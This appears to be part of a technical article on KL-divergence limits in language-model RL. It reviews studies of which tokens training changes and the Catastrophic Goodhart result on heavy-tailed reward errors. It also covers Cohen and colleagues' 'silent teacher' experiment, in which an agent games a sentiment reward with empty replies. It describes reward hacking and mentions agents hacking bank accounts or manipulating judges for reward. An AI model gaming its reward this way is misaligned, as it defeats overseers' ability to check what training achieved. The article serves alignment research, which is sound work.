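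Averages over tokens can hide a change in the same way. Suppose the base policy begins a 300-token answer with a certain word 1% of the time, and answers that begin with that word always recommend the supplement. If the optimised policy begins with it half the time, the divergence at the first token is 1.6 nats. The other 299 positions add nothing, because both policies continue in the same way after any given first word. The average is therefore 0.005 nats per token, the same as for a policy whose style shifts very slightly at every position. Plotting the divergence at each position would distinguish the two policies, but the total and the average would not.

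### Which tokens reinforcement learning changes

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 look for such decisive tokens in reasoning models, which write out their working before answering. Most of these models were trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The researchers give the same text to the base model and the trained model and compare their next-token probabilities at each position.

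Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team did this in *Sparse but Critical* (2026) with Qwen2.5-32B and two models trained from it, one with SimpleRL, a fairly conservative recipe, and the other with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows larger updates. On solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, the difference was near zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Even without a KL penalty, training left most next-token choices almost unchanged. On average, the differences were largest near the start of a response and rose slightly again at the end, though individual responses varied a good deal.

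The team based these percentages on the Jensen–Shannon divergence rather than KL. It compares each model with the average of the two and never exceeds about 0.69 nats. If one model is certain of a token and the other gives it a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence is 13.8 nats, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.69. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is good for finding changed positions, but its values do not add up to the total KL.

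*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler criterion, whether the base and trained models rank different tokens first. Across four pairs of models, this happened at 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the trained model's top token was nearly always among the base model's five most likely tokens, and its average rank was a little below second. The base model was much less certain at these positions than elsewhere.

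Supervised fine-tuning seems to change more than reinforcement learning does. In the Qwen team's comparison, it produced larger differences across the whole response than DAPO did. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports a similar contrast for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Reinforcement learning mainly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", while supervised fine-tuning also shifted many words irrelevant to the task.

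Even quite different models will agree on most tokens, because much of any text is easy to predict from what precedes it. A low percentage of disagreement therefore does not by itself show that training made only a slight change. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with a reasoning model of 8 billion that was not trained from it. The two disagreed markedly on only about 8% of tokens, mostly early ones concerned with planning.

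### Swapping only the changed tokens

To test whether the changed tokens matter, the Qwen team let one model write and took a token from the other wherever their predictions differed strongly. These are the results for AIME 2024, with average numbers of swaps per response:

| Model that writes | Source of the swapped tokens | Tokens swapped | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
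| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 26% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | under 8.5% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was enough to raise the base model to SimpleRL's accuracy or to undo that gain. Accuracy changed steadily with the number of swaps, so the gain came from many decisions, though even the first few swaps had a measurable effect. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable in context, and a person would often consider them interchangeable with the tokens they replaced.

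The same team later compared ways of choosing which tokens to swap, in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026). Selecting positions by KL divergence worked better than selecting them by the base model's uncertainty. The best criterion was the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for the token the base model had just sampled. Replacing about 10% of tokens, chosen because training had made them much less likely, was enough to reach the trained model's accuracy, while random replacement improved accuracy far more slowly. KL averages these log ratios over possible tokens, so it doesn't show which particular token training had made less likely.

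Akgül and colleagues report that their swaps reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, which follows almost automatically from their method. Both models always chose their most likely token, so replacing the base model's token wherever the two disagreed reproduces the trained model's answer. Their more informative test used the trained model's choice only where the base model was uncertain. This affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens, matched the trained model's accuracy for one of the four pairs, and greatly improved accuracy for the other three.

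Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, avoided this problem by sampling at random from the base model wherever the two models had the same most probable token. Where the most probable tokens differed, they inserted the trained model's. On 120 AIME problems, the base model (Qwen3-4B-Base) solved 10.0% and the trained model 19.3%. The mixture solved 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain, although only about 4% of its tokens came from the trained model. Its responses were also nearly twice as long as the base model's, so the inserted tokens had changed what the base model wrote after them.

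Every response from the mixture began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to start with that word and letting it write the rest itself raised accuracy to 13.2%, which recovered 35% of the gain. The exact share is uncertain, because the base model's accuracy varied by about two points between runs, and forcing the opening "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found a larger role for the opening than Zhang and colleagues did. The KL divergence between the base and trained models peaked at the first two tokens, and forcing a short opening recovered most of the accuracy gain. This matched about 50 steps of reinforcement learning for a Qwen model and 100 for an Olmo model. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues used harder problems or because the models were different, since an opening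 helps only if the base model can continue well from it.

Inserting a useful word in the wrong place can lower a model's accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work. When they made the base model write "Wait" by a fixed rule, at formulaic section headings, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%.

### A few tokens can use many nats

These experiments support the idea that well-aimed changes can have large effects, but changing only a few tokens can still produce a large KL divergence. We can calculate a minimum divergence for the method used by Zhang and colleagues. Where the models have the same most likely token, the mixture samples exactly as the base model does, so the divergence is zero. Where they differ, the mixture always outputs a token that is not the base model's most likely one and so has a base probability of at most one half.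 Each such token adds at least $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence.

The mixture's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, and 4% of that is about 250 tokens. Its divergence from the base model, sampled with the same settings, is therefore at least about 170 nats per response. That is not a small budget, even though the average per token could be as low as 0.03 nats.

The forced opening is a better example of a low-divergence change. It diverges from the base model only at the first token, where the divergence equals minus the logarithm of the base model's probability of writing "Alright". If that probability were one in a thousand, the divergence would be 6.9 nats, and even at one in a million it would be 13.8. About a third of the accuracy gain may therefore be achievable with less than a tenth of the mixture's divergence.

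The experiments all measured success at tasks such as mathematics, where the changes improved performance. The same arithmetic would apply if an opening word made a harmful answer more likely, but these studies do not show how often training leads a model to use such a word.

### Changes that are small in the weights

A small change to the weights is not necessarily a small change in KL. Akgül and colleagues added a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to each base model and trained only the adapter to imitate the corresponding reinforcement-learned model. Using 100 problems and an adapter with 0.27% to 0.49% of the base model's parameter count, they matched the reinforcement-learned model's accuracy on two sets of maths problems. This shows that a compact change can produce the new behaviour. It doesn't show that the new behaviour is close to the base model's, because an adapter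 that reproduces the reinforcement-learned model's probabilities also has the same KL divergence from the base.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* describes a targeted edit to the weights that makes the base model more likely to write the useful opening. The edit improved accuracy by about as much as forcing the opening did. The edited model's divergence from the base model depends on how much more likely the opening became and on whether the edit also affected other text. The number of weights changed does not determine either of these.

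Other interventions change a model's policy without changing its weights, by adjusting its internal activations as it writes. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), adjusting activations at some tokens closed about 76% of the gap between base models and reasoning models trained only by reinforcement learning, but only about 20% of the gap for QwQ-32B, whose training also included supervised examples.

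Reordering the units inside a layer of a neural network, together with their connections, changes many weights without changing any output probabilities, so the KL divergence is zero. But if a model's output layer has an adjustable offset for each token, adding 10 to just one offset multiplies that token's odds by about 22,000 at every position.

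## Two arguments that a policy can stay close to its base and still go wrong

In Lawrence Chan's example, a policy gained about 1,000 points of proxy reward from one overrated sentence, at a divergence of 0.08 nats. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that some reward distributions allow an unlimited gain at a divergence as close to zero as we like. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, make a separate argument that applies even to bounded rewards. They argue that a base policy trained to predict human behaviour gives too much probability to simple behaviour that people would never show, so an optimised policy can adopt that behaviour with little increase in KL divergence.

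### Heavy tails make extreme scores cheap

Suppose a policy raises the probability of a rare response from $p$ to some larger but still small value $q$, and the response scores $s$ points above average. The average proxy reward rises by about $qs$, and the divergence is at most $q\log(1/p)$. Each point of proxy reward therefore requires at most about $\log(1/p)/s$ nats of divergence.

Whether this cost can fall to zero depends on how quickly high scores become rare. A reward distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every $a>0$,

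$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{at}\,P_0(r>t)=\infty,$$

where $P_0(r>t)$ is the probability that a response from the base policy scores above $t$. In other words, extreme scores become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Lognormal and power-law distributions are heavy-tailed, while Gaussian and exponential ones are light-tailed. With a heavy tail, $\log(1/p)$ grows more slowly than the score, so each point of reward gets cheaper as the policy moves to rarer responses.

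The theorem of Kwa and colleagues states that if the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon>0$ some policy has an average reward above $M$ and a divergence below $\varepsilon$. To construct it, they choose a threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of all responses scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. They keep the relative probabilities the same within the group above the threshold and within the group below it. The favoured responses each score more than $t$, so they add at least about $c$ to the average. The divergence is at most about

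$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{P_0(r>t)},$$

which tends to zero as $t$ grows, because the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$.

The table shows the results of this recipe with $c=10$ for a power law with $P_0(r>t)=t^{-3}$ and an exponential distribution with $P_0(r>t)=e^{-t}$. The average reward rises by about 15 points for the power law and 10 for the exponential, whatever the threshold.

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL, power law (nats) | KL, exponential (nats) |
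|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Under the exponential distribution, raising the threshold does not reduce the divergence, and even the tilted policy must diverge by 7.6 nats to gain 10 points. Under the power law, the divergence tends to zero as the threshold $t$ rises. If the policy raises the probability of exceeding the threshold to $t^{-0.8}$ instead of $10/t$, the gain grows without limit and the divergence still tends to zero.

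The same construction works for a language model because the reward depends only on the finished response. As with the tilted policy, all of the divergence comes from changes that affect the reward.

The tilted policy does not exist for such rewards, because the constant $Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]$ is infinite for every $\beta$. No policy maximises the penalised reward, however strong the KL penalty is.

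### What happens to the gold reward

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the gold reward is light-tailed, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the gold reward stays at the base policy's level. They prove that as a policy's divergence from the base shrinks to zero, so does the change in the average of any light-tailed quantity. For example, if gold rewards are Gaussian, a policy 0.0003 nats from the base can move their average by at most 0.024 standard deviations under the square-root limit.

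They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The name refers to optimisation that achieves nothing, not to a disaster in the ordinary sense, since the average gold reward hardly moves. But if a few rare responses do enormous damage, giving the gold reward a heavy lower tail, its average can fall a long way even when the KL divergence is small. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier forum post with the same argument, mentions that the gold reward could then fall to minus infinity.

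The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty strength, the proxy reward and the divergence are more likely to both grow, which could also let the gold reward rise. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget, which a policy can use to improve quality, to exploit the error more often, or to exploit it more severely. They argue informally, without a proof, that once the proxy reward is large, a policy can raise it most by giving up quality to exploit the error more severely.

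A more encouraging theorem covers light-tailed errors. If the error is independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit, the gold reward of the tilted policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Because the two parts are independent, multiplying probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ tilts each part separately, so the gold reward rises as if the error were absent.

However, the theorem needs a stricter condition than the one they state, because their definition of a light tail includes exponential distributions. Suppose the gold reward is standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 1. The tilted policy exists only for $\beta>1$, and the mean gold reward rises by $1/\beta$, which is less than one standard deviation. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the divergence grows without limit, and almost all of it comes from the change in the error's distribution. The result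 holds for tails that fall faster than any exponential, such as Gaussian ones.

It also matters whether the error is independent of the gold reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the gold reward is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of gold reward. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the gold reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. If we keep only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a very high threshold, nearly all of them have gold rewards between −1 and 1 and large errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average gold reward as 0. We calculate it as 1, because a higher gold reward makes it slightly easier to reach the threshold. In either case, the average gold reward stops rising.

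This may explain why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation even though typical reward models seem to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those experiments depended on the gold reward, but they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy tails.

### Selection with heavy-tailed error

Best-of-n cannot reproduce this construction, because it makes no response more than n times as likely. Under the power law in the table, best-of-1,000 raises the average reward by about 12 points at 5.91 nats, whereas the constructed policy gains 15 points at 0.0003 nats. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proves a similar limit, that the best-of-n reward grows at most roughly as $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. The parameter $\theta$ describes the reward's tail, where 2 is Gaussian-like, 1 is exponential-like and anything below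 1 is heavy. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples doubles $\log n$, which multiplies this limit by about 1.4 for $\theta=2$ and by 4 for $\theta=\tfrac12$.

A limited proxy reward doesn't guarantee a better gold reward. Kwa and colleagues study a simpler kind of selection that keeps only responses with a proxy reward above a threshold. They assume that error and gold reward are independent. If the error's tail is heavy enough, and sufficiently heavier than the gold reward's, the average gold reward of the selected responses returns to the base level as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high proxy reward then almost always comes from an enormous error, which gives no information about quality. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential and the gold reward has no upper limit, the average gold reward grows without limit as the threshold rises.

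*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* proves nothing about best-of-n itself. In the comments on the paper, an author writes that the same result "should hold" for best-of-n. This is plausible, because with large n the selected response usually comes from about the top 1/n of responses. However, the paper supports the claim only with a simulation.

For the simulation, Kwa and colleagues drew gold rewards and errors from various distributions and ran best-of-n 100 times for each n up to 65,536. They gave the gold reward twice the standard deviation of the error wherever the error's variance was finite. With Gaussian errors, the gold reward rose steadily. With errors from a lognormal distribution or a Student t-distribution, which has power-law tails, it rose and then declined. In five of these six cases, the decline began around 100 to 1,000 samples. They put the peak of the sixth at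 about 100,000, beyond the largest n they report. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, selection never noticeably improved the gold reward.

Most of these best-of-n runs therefore raised the gold reward before it began to fall, unlike the policies in the theorem, whose gold reward stays at the base level.

### Whether real reward errors have heavy tails

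Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with both models, and 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat with Starling alone. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were approximately Gaussian. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

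The texts generated by Llama are the more relevant test, since a chat model is a more realistic base policy than one that outputs random tokens. But 16,000 samples provide little information about responses rarer than one in 16,000, and a policy can make a response of about that rarity certain with a KL divergence of 9.7 nats from the base.

To look further into the tail, they used a search method that repeatedly changes tokens to raise the reward. The best text it found scored about 2.2, only two or three points above the average, and was extremely unlikely under the chat model, with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points, so each point would require more than 500 nats. With the same divergence, a policy could gain far more by producing only the top-scoring one in 600,000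 of the base policy's responses.

The search looked for high scores and ignored probability, so it could have missed more ordinary text with a moderately high score. It also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. Strictly speaking, no reward model with a limited input length can be heavy-tailed, because it has finitely many possible inputs and therefore a highest score. The practical concern is a score large enough relative to its rarity to make $\log(1/p)/s$ small, and these measurements give no evidence of one.

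In a further experiment, Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO, treating a reward model as the gold reward. They added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared, and adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the model produced reasonable text with too many "the"s. Later it produced long runs of the word, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. They do not report the final policy's divergence. A reward that large could easily have overwhelmed a controller that adjusts the penalty gradually, so the run does not show that the policy stayed near the base.

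*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* gives several reasons to expect heavier tails in more open-ended tasks. Agents in simulated worlds have exploited faults in the physics to get values thousands of times higher than normal. Financial returns and wealth are heavy-tailed, so an agent rewarded for its wealth could gain most from a tiny chance of hacking its bank account. An agent might also manipulate a judge with an unlimited rating scale into giving an enormous score.

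One reader of the post objected that training would have to sample some of these extreme responses to learn them, and that developers could easily spot such outliers. The author agreed and changed his description of them from "impossible" to notice to "difficult" to notice. He was mainly worried about future training methods in which the agent learns from situations that developers cannot observe. The power-law example supports the reader's objection. At a threshold of 10,000, the base policy exceeds the threshold only once in a trillion draws, so training would need a gradual path to those responses, like the one that word count provided in the PPO experiment.

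Bounding the reward removes the problem in theory, and clipping is an easy way to bound it. But clipping can introduce a new error if real outcomes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose clipped reward is the same for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* later confirmed the theoretical weakness of KL. Its experiments use deliberately heavy-tailed rewards and attack the reward through particular tokens, so they don't show that ordinary reward models have the problem. Heavy-tailed error is a good reason not to rely on KL with unbounded rewards, but it is currently an unlikely explanation for most overoptimisation.

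### Why a predictor leaves room for simple behaviour

The second argument concerns the base policy. Suppose the developers trust a human demonstrator and want the agent to do nothing the demonstrator wouldn't do. Any policy with a finite KL divergence from the demonstrator gives zero probability to actions the demonstrator would never take. But developers can only measure the divergence from a model trained on limited data to predict the demonstrator. In a new situation, that data may not settle what the demonstrator would do, so the model gives some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take.

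Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised predictor called Solomonoff induction. It gives every computable hypothesis about the data a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of a program that computes the hypothesis. As data arrive, it increases the weights of hypotheses that predicted them well. Its prediction, written $\xi$, is the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions.

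Their Theorem 1 concerns an event $E$ that has just happened for the first time. Let $h$ be the history so far, $U$ the reward function, and $v$ any value below the highest expected reward that a policy could achieve according to $\xi$. Then some policy $\pi$ has an expected reward above $v$ and a total divergence over the rest of the interaction of

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)<\frac{d+C(U)+C(E)+C\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)}{\log 2}.$$

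The Kolmogorov complexity $C$ of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. $C(U)$ is small if the reward is simple to specify, and $C(E)$ is small if the new event is simple to describe. The third term is the complexity of a number that the program uses to check whether its search has found a good enough policy. Since $v$ can be any value below the optimum, we can choose it to make this number short. The constant $d$ depends on the programming language but not on the reward or the event.

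The length of the interaction does not appear in the formula, and neither does any measure of how strange the policy's behaviour is.

The proof modifies every hypothesis in the predictor:

1. For each program, write a new one that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and afterwards acts to get a high reward.
2. The new program is longer by at most $d+C(U)+C(E)+C(v\,\xi(h))$ bits. If we call this number $B$, its starting weight is at least $2^{-B}$ times that of the original.
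3. Before $E$, both programs made identical predictions, so no amount of earlier data could favour the original.
4. When $E$ happens, the new programs therefore still have a combined weight of at least $2^{-B}$.
5. The predictor then gives any sequence of reward-seeking actions at least $2^{-B}$ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The logarithm of the density ratio is at most $B\log 2$ for every sequence, so the KL divergence is too.

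The proof gives a bound of 0.69 nats per bit. The published formula divides by $\log 2$ instead of multiplying, which makes the bound looser but still true. If $B$ were 30 bits, a complete switch to reward-seeking would take at most 21 nats. If $B$ were 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, more than many training runs use. The theorem does not establish which value is closer to reality, so it proves that the number of nats needed stops growing with length, but not that this number is small.

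The agent doesn't have to wait long for a suitable event. Cohen and colleagues also prove that simple events that have never happened before keep occurring, because reaching a particular step for the first time counts as such an event. Until a suitable event occurs, the agent can imitate the base policy and use none of its budget.

The proof limits the density ratio of every action sequence, so a cap on that ratio would not prevent this failure unless it was below $2^B$. A bounded reward would not prevent it either, though both measures would prevent the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe.

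### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for this kind of behaviour in a language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral, a base model trained only to predict text, played the student. Mixtral was also the teacher's base policy. Another model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

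They first tried an ordinary KL penalty with PPO but could not find a suitable strength. A weak penalty stopped constraining the agent once it had found a high-scoring strategy, and a strong one prevented it from learning anything. So they built the KL budget into the policy. At each token, the policy mixed its own preferred distribution with Mixtral's, in proportions set to use a chosen part of the remaining budget. They ran three experiments with a total budget of 20 nats per conversation and four with 10 nats, but discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

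With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. These empty exchanges take few tokens, so many of them fit into one conversation. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more. Most of the divergence from both changes came at the start. Once the transcript contained several empty exchanges, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to more of them, so continuing the pattern added very little divergence.

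A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to make the change of spacing or guarantee that every reply was empty. It still used nearly all of that budget to make empty replies more likely, with moderate success.

They asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts, with these results:

| Comparison | First policy judged better | First policy judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
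| 20 nats against the base policy | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the base policy | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The margins of error were two to five percentage points. More optimisation made the teacher worse and simpler, although 20 nats over 256 tokens is only 0.08 nats per token.

### Total and per-token budgets in long interactions

Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. Although this halved the divergence per token, the teacher's replies were empty about as often as before with 10 nats, and more often with 20 nats. In a longer conversation, a larger share of the text comes after the switch.

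They therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL. A limit of 0.04 nats per token allows about 10 nats in a 256-token conversation. In an agent's 100,000-token transcript, it allows 4,000 nats, far more than it takes for the agent to abandon its normal behaviour at the start.

A fixed total budget has the opposite weakness. Suppose a useful change of style uses 0.01 nats at every token. Over 100,000 tokens it uses 1,000 nats, so a total budget of 20 nats rules it out but still allows the switch to silence. Tightening the total budget as interactions get longer would rule out gradual, harmless changes long before sudden, harmful ones.

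### How far the experiment supports the theory

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not test the theorem directly. Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, and they consider both Mixtral and their training too weak to show the full failure. In the theorem, the agent's behaviour is simple because a short program can search for the highest reward, whereas silence is simple because it is an easy pattern to continue. The experiment shows that an agent can redirect a base model towards a simple behaviour, but not that it can make the base model pursue rewards in general.

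The agent's design may also have favoured simple behaviour. The trainable part that chose its tokens was a single layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations. A more flexible policy might have found a more complex strategy with a higher reward.

Mixtral's training objective gives it a similar weakness, even though it is not a Bayesian predictor. The training loss is the average negative log-probability of the text that occurs. If a model wrongly assigns 1/22,000 of its probability to silent teachers, the loss rises by only about 0.00005 nats per conversation. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the model to correct the error, yet at 10 nats an optimiser can make silence the policy's normal behaviour.

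Cohen and colleagues argue that Mixtral overestimates silence, because they find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who was apologising for bothering them. If they are right, the policy is further from real teachers than its 10 nats from Mixtral suggest. But the one-in-22,000 figure applies only if the policy always falls silent. A policy that fell silent in half of its conversations could stay within 10 nats even if Mixtral did so in only one in two billion, and the policies with 10 nats were only moderately successful. An estimate of how often Mixtral and real teachers fall silent would show whether Mixtral overestimates it.

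A budget of 10 to 20 nats is small for reinforcement learning, where Bai and colleagues worked with divergences of up to about 100 nats. Choosing the best of six replies at each of ten turns would use roughly 10 nats. But the budget is large for a single choice among whole conversations, where 10 nats corresponds to best-of-60,000 and 20 nats to best-of-1.3-billion. If one in 22,000 conversations from the base policy were silent, and silent conversations had the highest reward, best-of-60,000 would return a silent one 93% of the time. So the failure does not depend on training the agent, and choosing among samples would be no safer at the same divergence.

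Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base policy. Their pessimistic predictor gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If the true demonstrator is among those hypotheses, the predictor never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Any policy within a KL budget of this predictor is then within the same budget of the demonstrator. The predictor's probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a predictor efficiently for a language model, and staying near human behaviour could also prevent an agent from doing much better than people.

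Readers raised the last point in the discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a forum post about the paper. One argued that we can often recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if we would never take the steps towards it ourselves. Another compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that cause a classifier to mislabel them, and suggested applying the KL penalty to summaries of a conversation as well as to its tokens. A summary would make the silence obvious. But by the data processing inequality, the KL divergence between summaries cannot exceed the divergence between the conversations. A penalty on summaries could therefore help only if it was stricter than the one on the text, or if its estimate of normal behaviour came from something more reliable than the base model.

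## Other measures tested on the same cases

KL divergence gives an incomplete or misleading figure for four policies from the earlier sections. They make a good test for the alternatives.

- Ignored drift: training raises a rewarded feature by two standard deviations and also shifts the tone, which the reward ignores, by four. The divergence is 10 nats, although 2 nats are enough for the same reward.
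- Rare exploit: the policy raises one wildly overrated sentence from one in a million to 1%, at 0.08 nats.
- Pass/fail reward: half of the base policy's responses pass, and the optimised policy always passes. The divergence is 0.69 nats, and best-of-10 and best-of-1,000 both come very close to this policy.
- Proxy-only shift: the proxy and the quantity we want have a correlation of 0.8, but the policy raises only the proxy, by 3.24 standard deviations. The divergence is 14.6 nats, compared with 5.25 for a shift that keeps the correlation and improves both.

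### Measuring the score reached

The simplest alternative is the gain in average proxy reward, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]$. Computing it requires only scored samples from both policies. Gao and colleagues suggested it because best-of-n and reinforcement learning both optimise it directly, and their curves for the two methods looked more alike when plotted against it than against KL.

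Its weakness is that scores from different reward models are not comparable, because a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero or unit. Gao and colleagues therefore recentred the scores of every reward model and rescaled the proxies using a validation set. Wahi warns that the gap between proxy and gold reward also changes if someone rescales the proxy or adds a constant to it.

Dividing the gain by the standard deviation of the base policy's scores often helps, but not with the rare exploit, which adds about 1,000 points to the average reward. That gain is 35 standard deviations if we estimate the spread from ordinary sentences alone, and 10 if the estimate includes the overrated sentence, which most samples of a few thousand sentences would miss.

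A response's percentile among the base policy's samples does not depend on units at all. We can express it as the n that best-of-n would need to do equally well. Without ties, best-of-n beats a fresh base response with probability $n/(n+1)$, so a policy with win rate $w$ matches

$$n=\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

Another way to find a matching n is to choose the n for which best-of-n sampling gives the same average proxy reward, but the measure then depends on the reward values again.

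A method's best-of-n equivalent can differ greatly depending on whether it is matched on average reward or win rate. A tilted policy that gains two standard deviations of Gaussian reward matches best-of-27 on average reward but only best-of-12 on win rate, because its scores are more spread out and it loses more often. The rare exploit matches best-of-9,550 on average reward but only best-of-1.02 on win rate, because 99% of its responses are ordinary. A paper that reports a "best-of-n equivalent" therefore needs to specify which of the two it matched.

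Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a precursor to this measure in 2008, which counts optimisation in "bits". An outcome's score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good, so an outcome in the top 1/1,024 scores 10 bits. If the possible outcomes are the base policy's responses, any passing response under the pass/fail reward scores 1 bit, and the overrated sentence scores 20. Bits describe a single outcome well, but averaging them over a policy's responses again hides the exploit, since the average is 1.44 bits for the base policy and 1.63 for the policy with the exploit.

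### Measuring how much likelier responses become

The remaining candidates use the density ratio $\rho$, which is a response's probability under the optimised policy divided by its probability under the base policy. The largest density ratio is at most $n$ for best-of-$n$.

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, an optimiser designed to limit the largest density ratio. It ranks the base policy's responses by score and draws one at random from the top $1/M$, so no density ratio exceeds $M$. This limits the expected harm in the same way as the cap of $n$ does for best-of-n. No other policy with the same cap has a higher average proxy reward. With Gaussian rewards and a cap of 16, the quantiliser raises the average proxy reward by 1.97 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16.

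Chi-squared divergence is the average of the density ratio itself, minus one, whereas KL is the average of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\rho(y)]-1.$$

For a quantiliser, every returned response has a density ratio of exactly $M$, so the KL divergence is $\log M$ and chi-squared is $M-1$. The three measures then contain the same information. In general they differ, and they always satisfy

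$$e^{\mathrm{KL}}\;\le\;1+\chi^2\;\le\;\text{largest density ratio}.$$

The gaps between the three numbers show how unevenly the policy has raised the probabilities of its responses. For the rare exploit, the numbers are 1.09, 101 and 10,000.

The largest ratio is infinite for any shift of a Gaussian distribution, however small. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use a quantity that avoids this problem, the $\mathcal{E}_M$-divergence:

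$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[\max\{\rho(y)-M,\,0\}\big].$$

It is the share of the policy's probability above a cap of $M$, which is the amount that would have to move to bring the policy under the cap.

### Results on the four cases

The figures in brackets are for the same policy without the drift, or for the shift that keeps the correlation.

| Measure | Ignored drift | Rare exploit | Pass/fail | Proxy-only shift |
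|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | 10 (2) | 0.08 | 0.69 | 14.6 (5.25) |
| Gain in proxy reward | 2 s.d. (same) | 1,000 points | 0.5 points | 3.24 s.d. (same) |
| n with the same average reward | 27 (same) | 9,550 | no finite n | 1,000 (same) |
| n with the same win rate | 12 (same) | 1.02 | no finite n | 90 (same) |
| Largest density ratio | infinite (infinite) | 10,000 | 2 | infinite (infinite) |
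| Probability above a cap of 100 | 83% (5%) | 1% | 0 | 95% (46%) |
| Chi-squared | 490 million (54) | 100 | 1 | 4.6 trillion (36,000) |

Under the pass/fail reward, best-of-n can approach the policy that always passes but never reach it. The no-ties formula would wrongly assign that policy n = 3, because its win rate is 75%, so the conversion needs to allow for ties.

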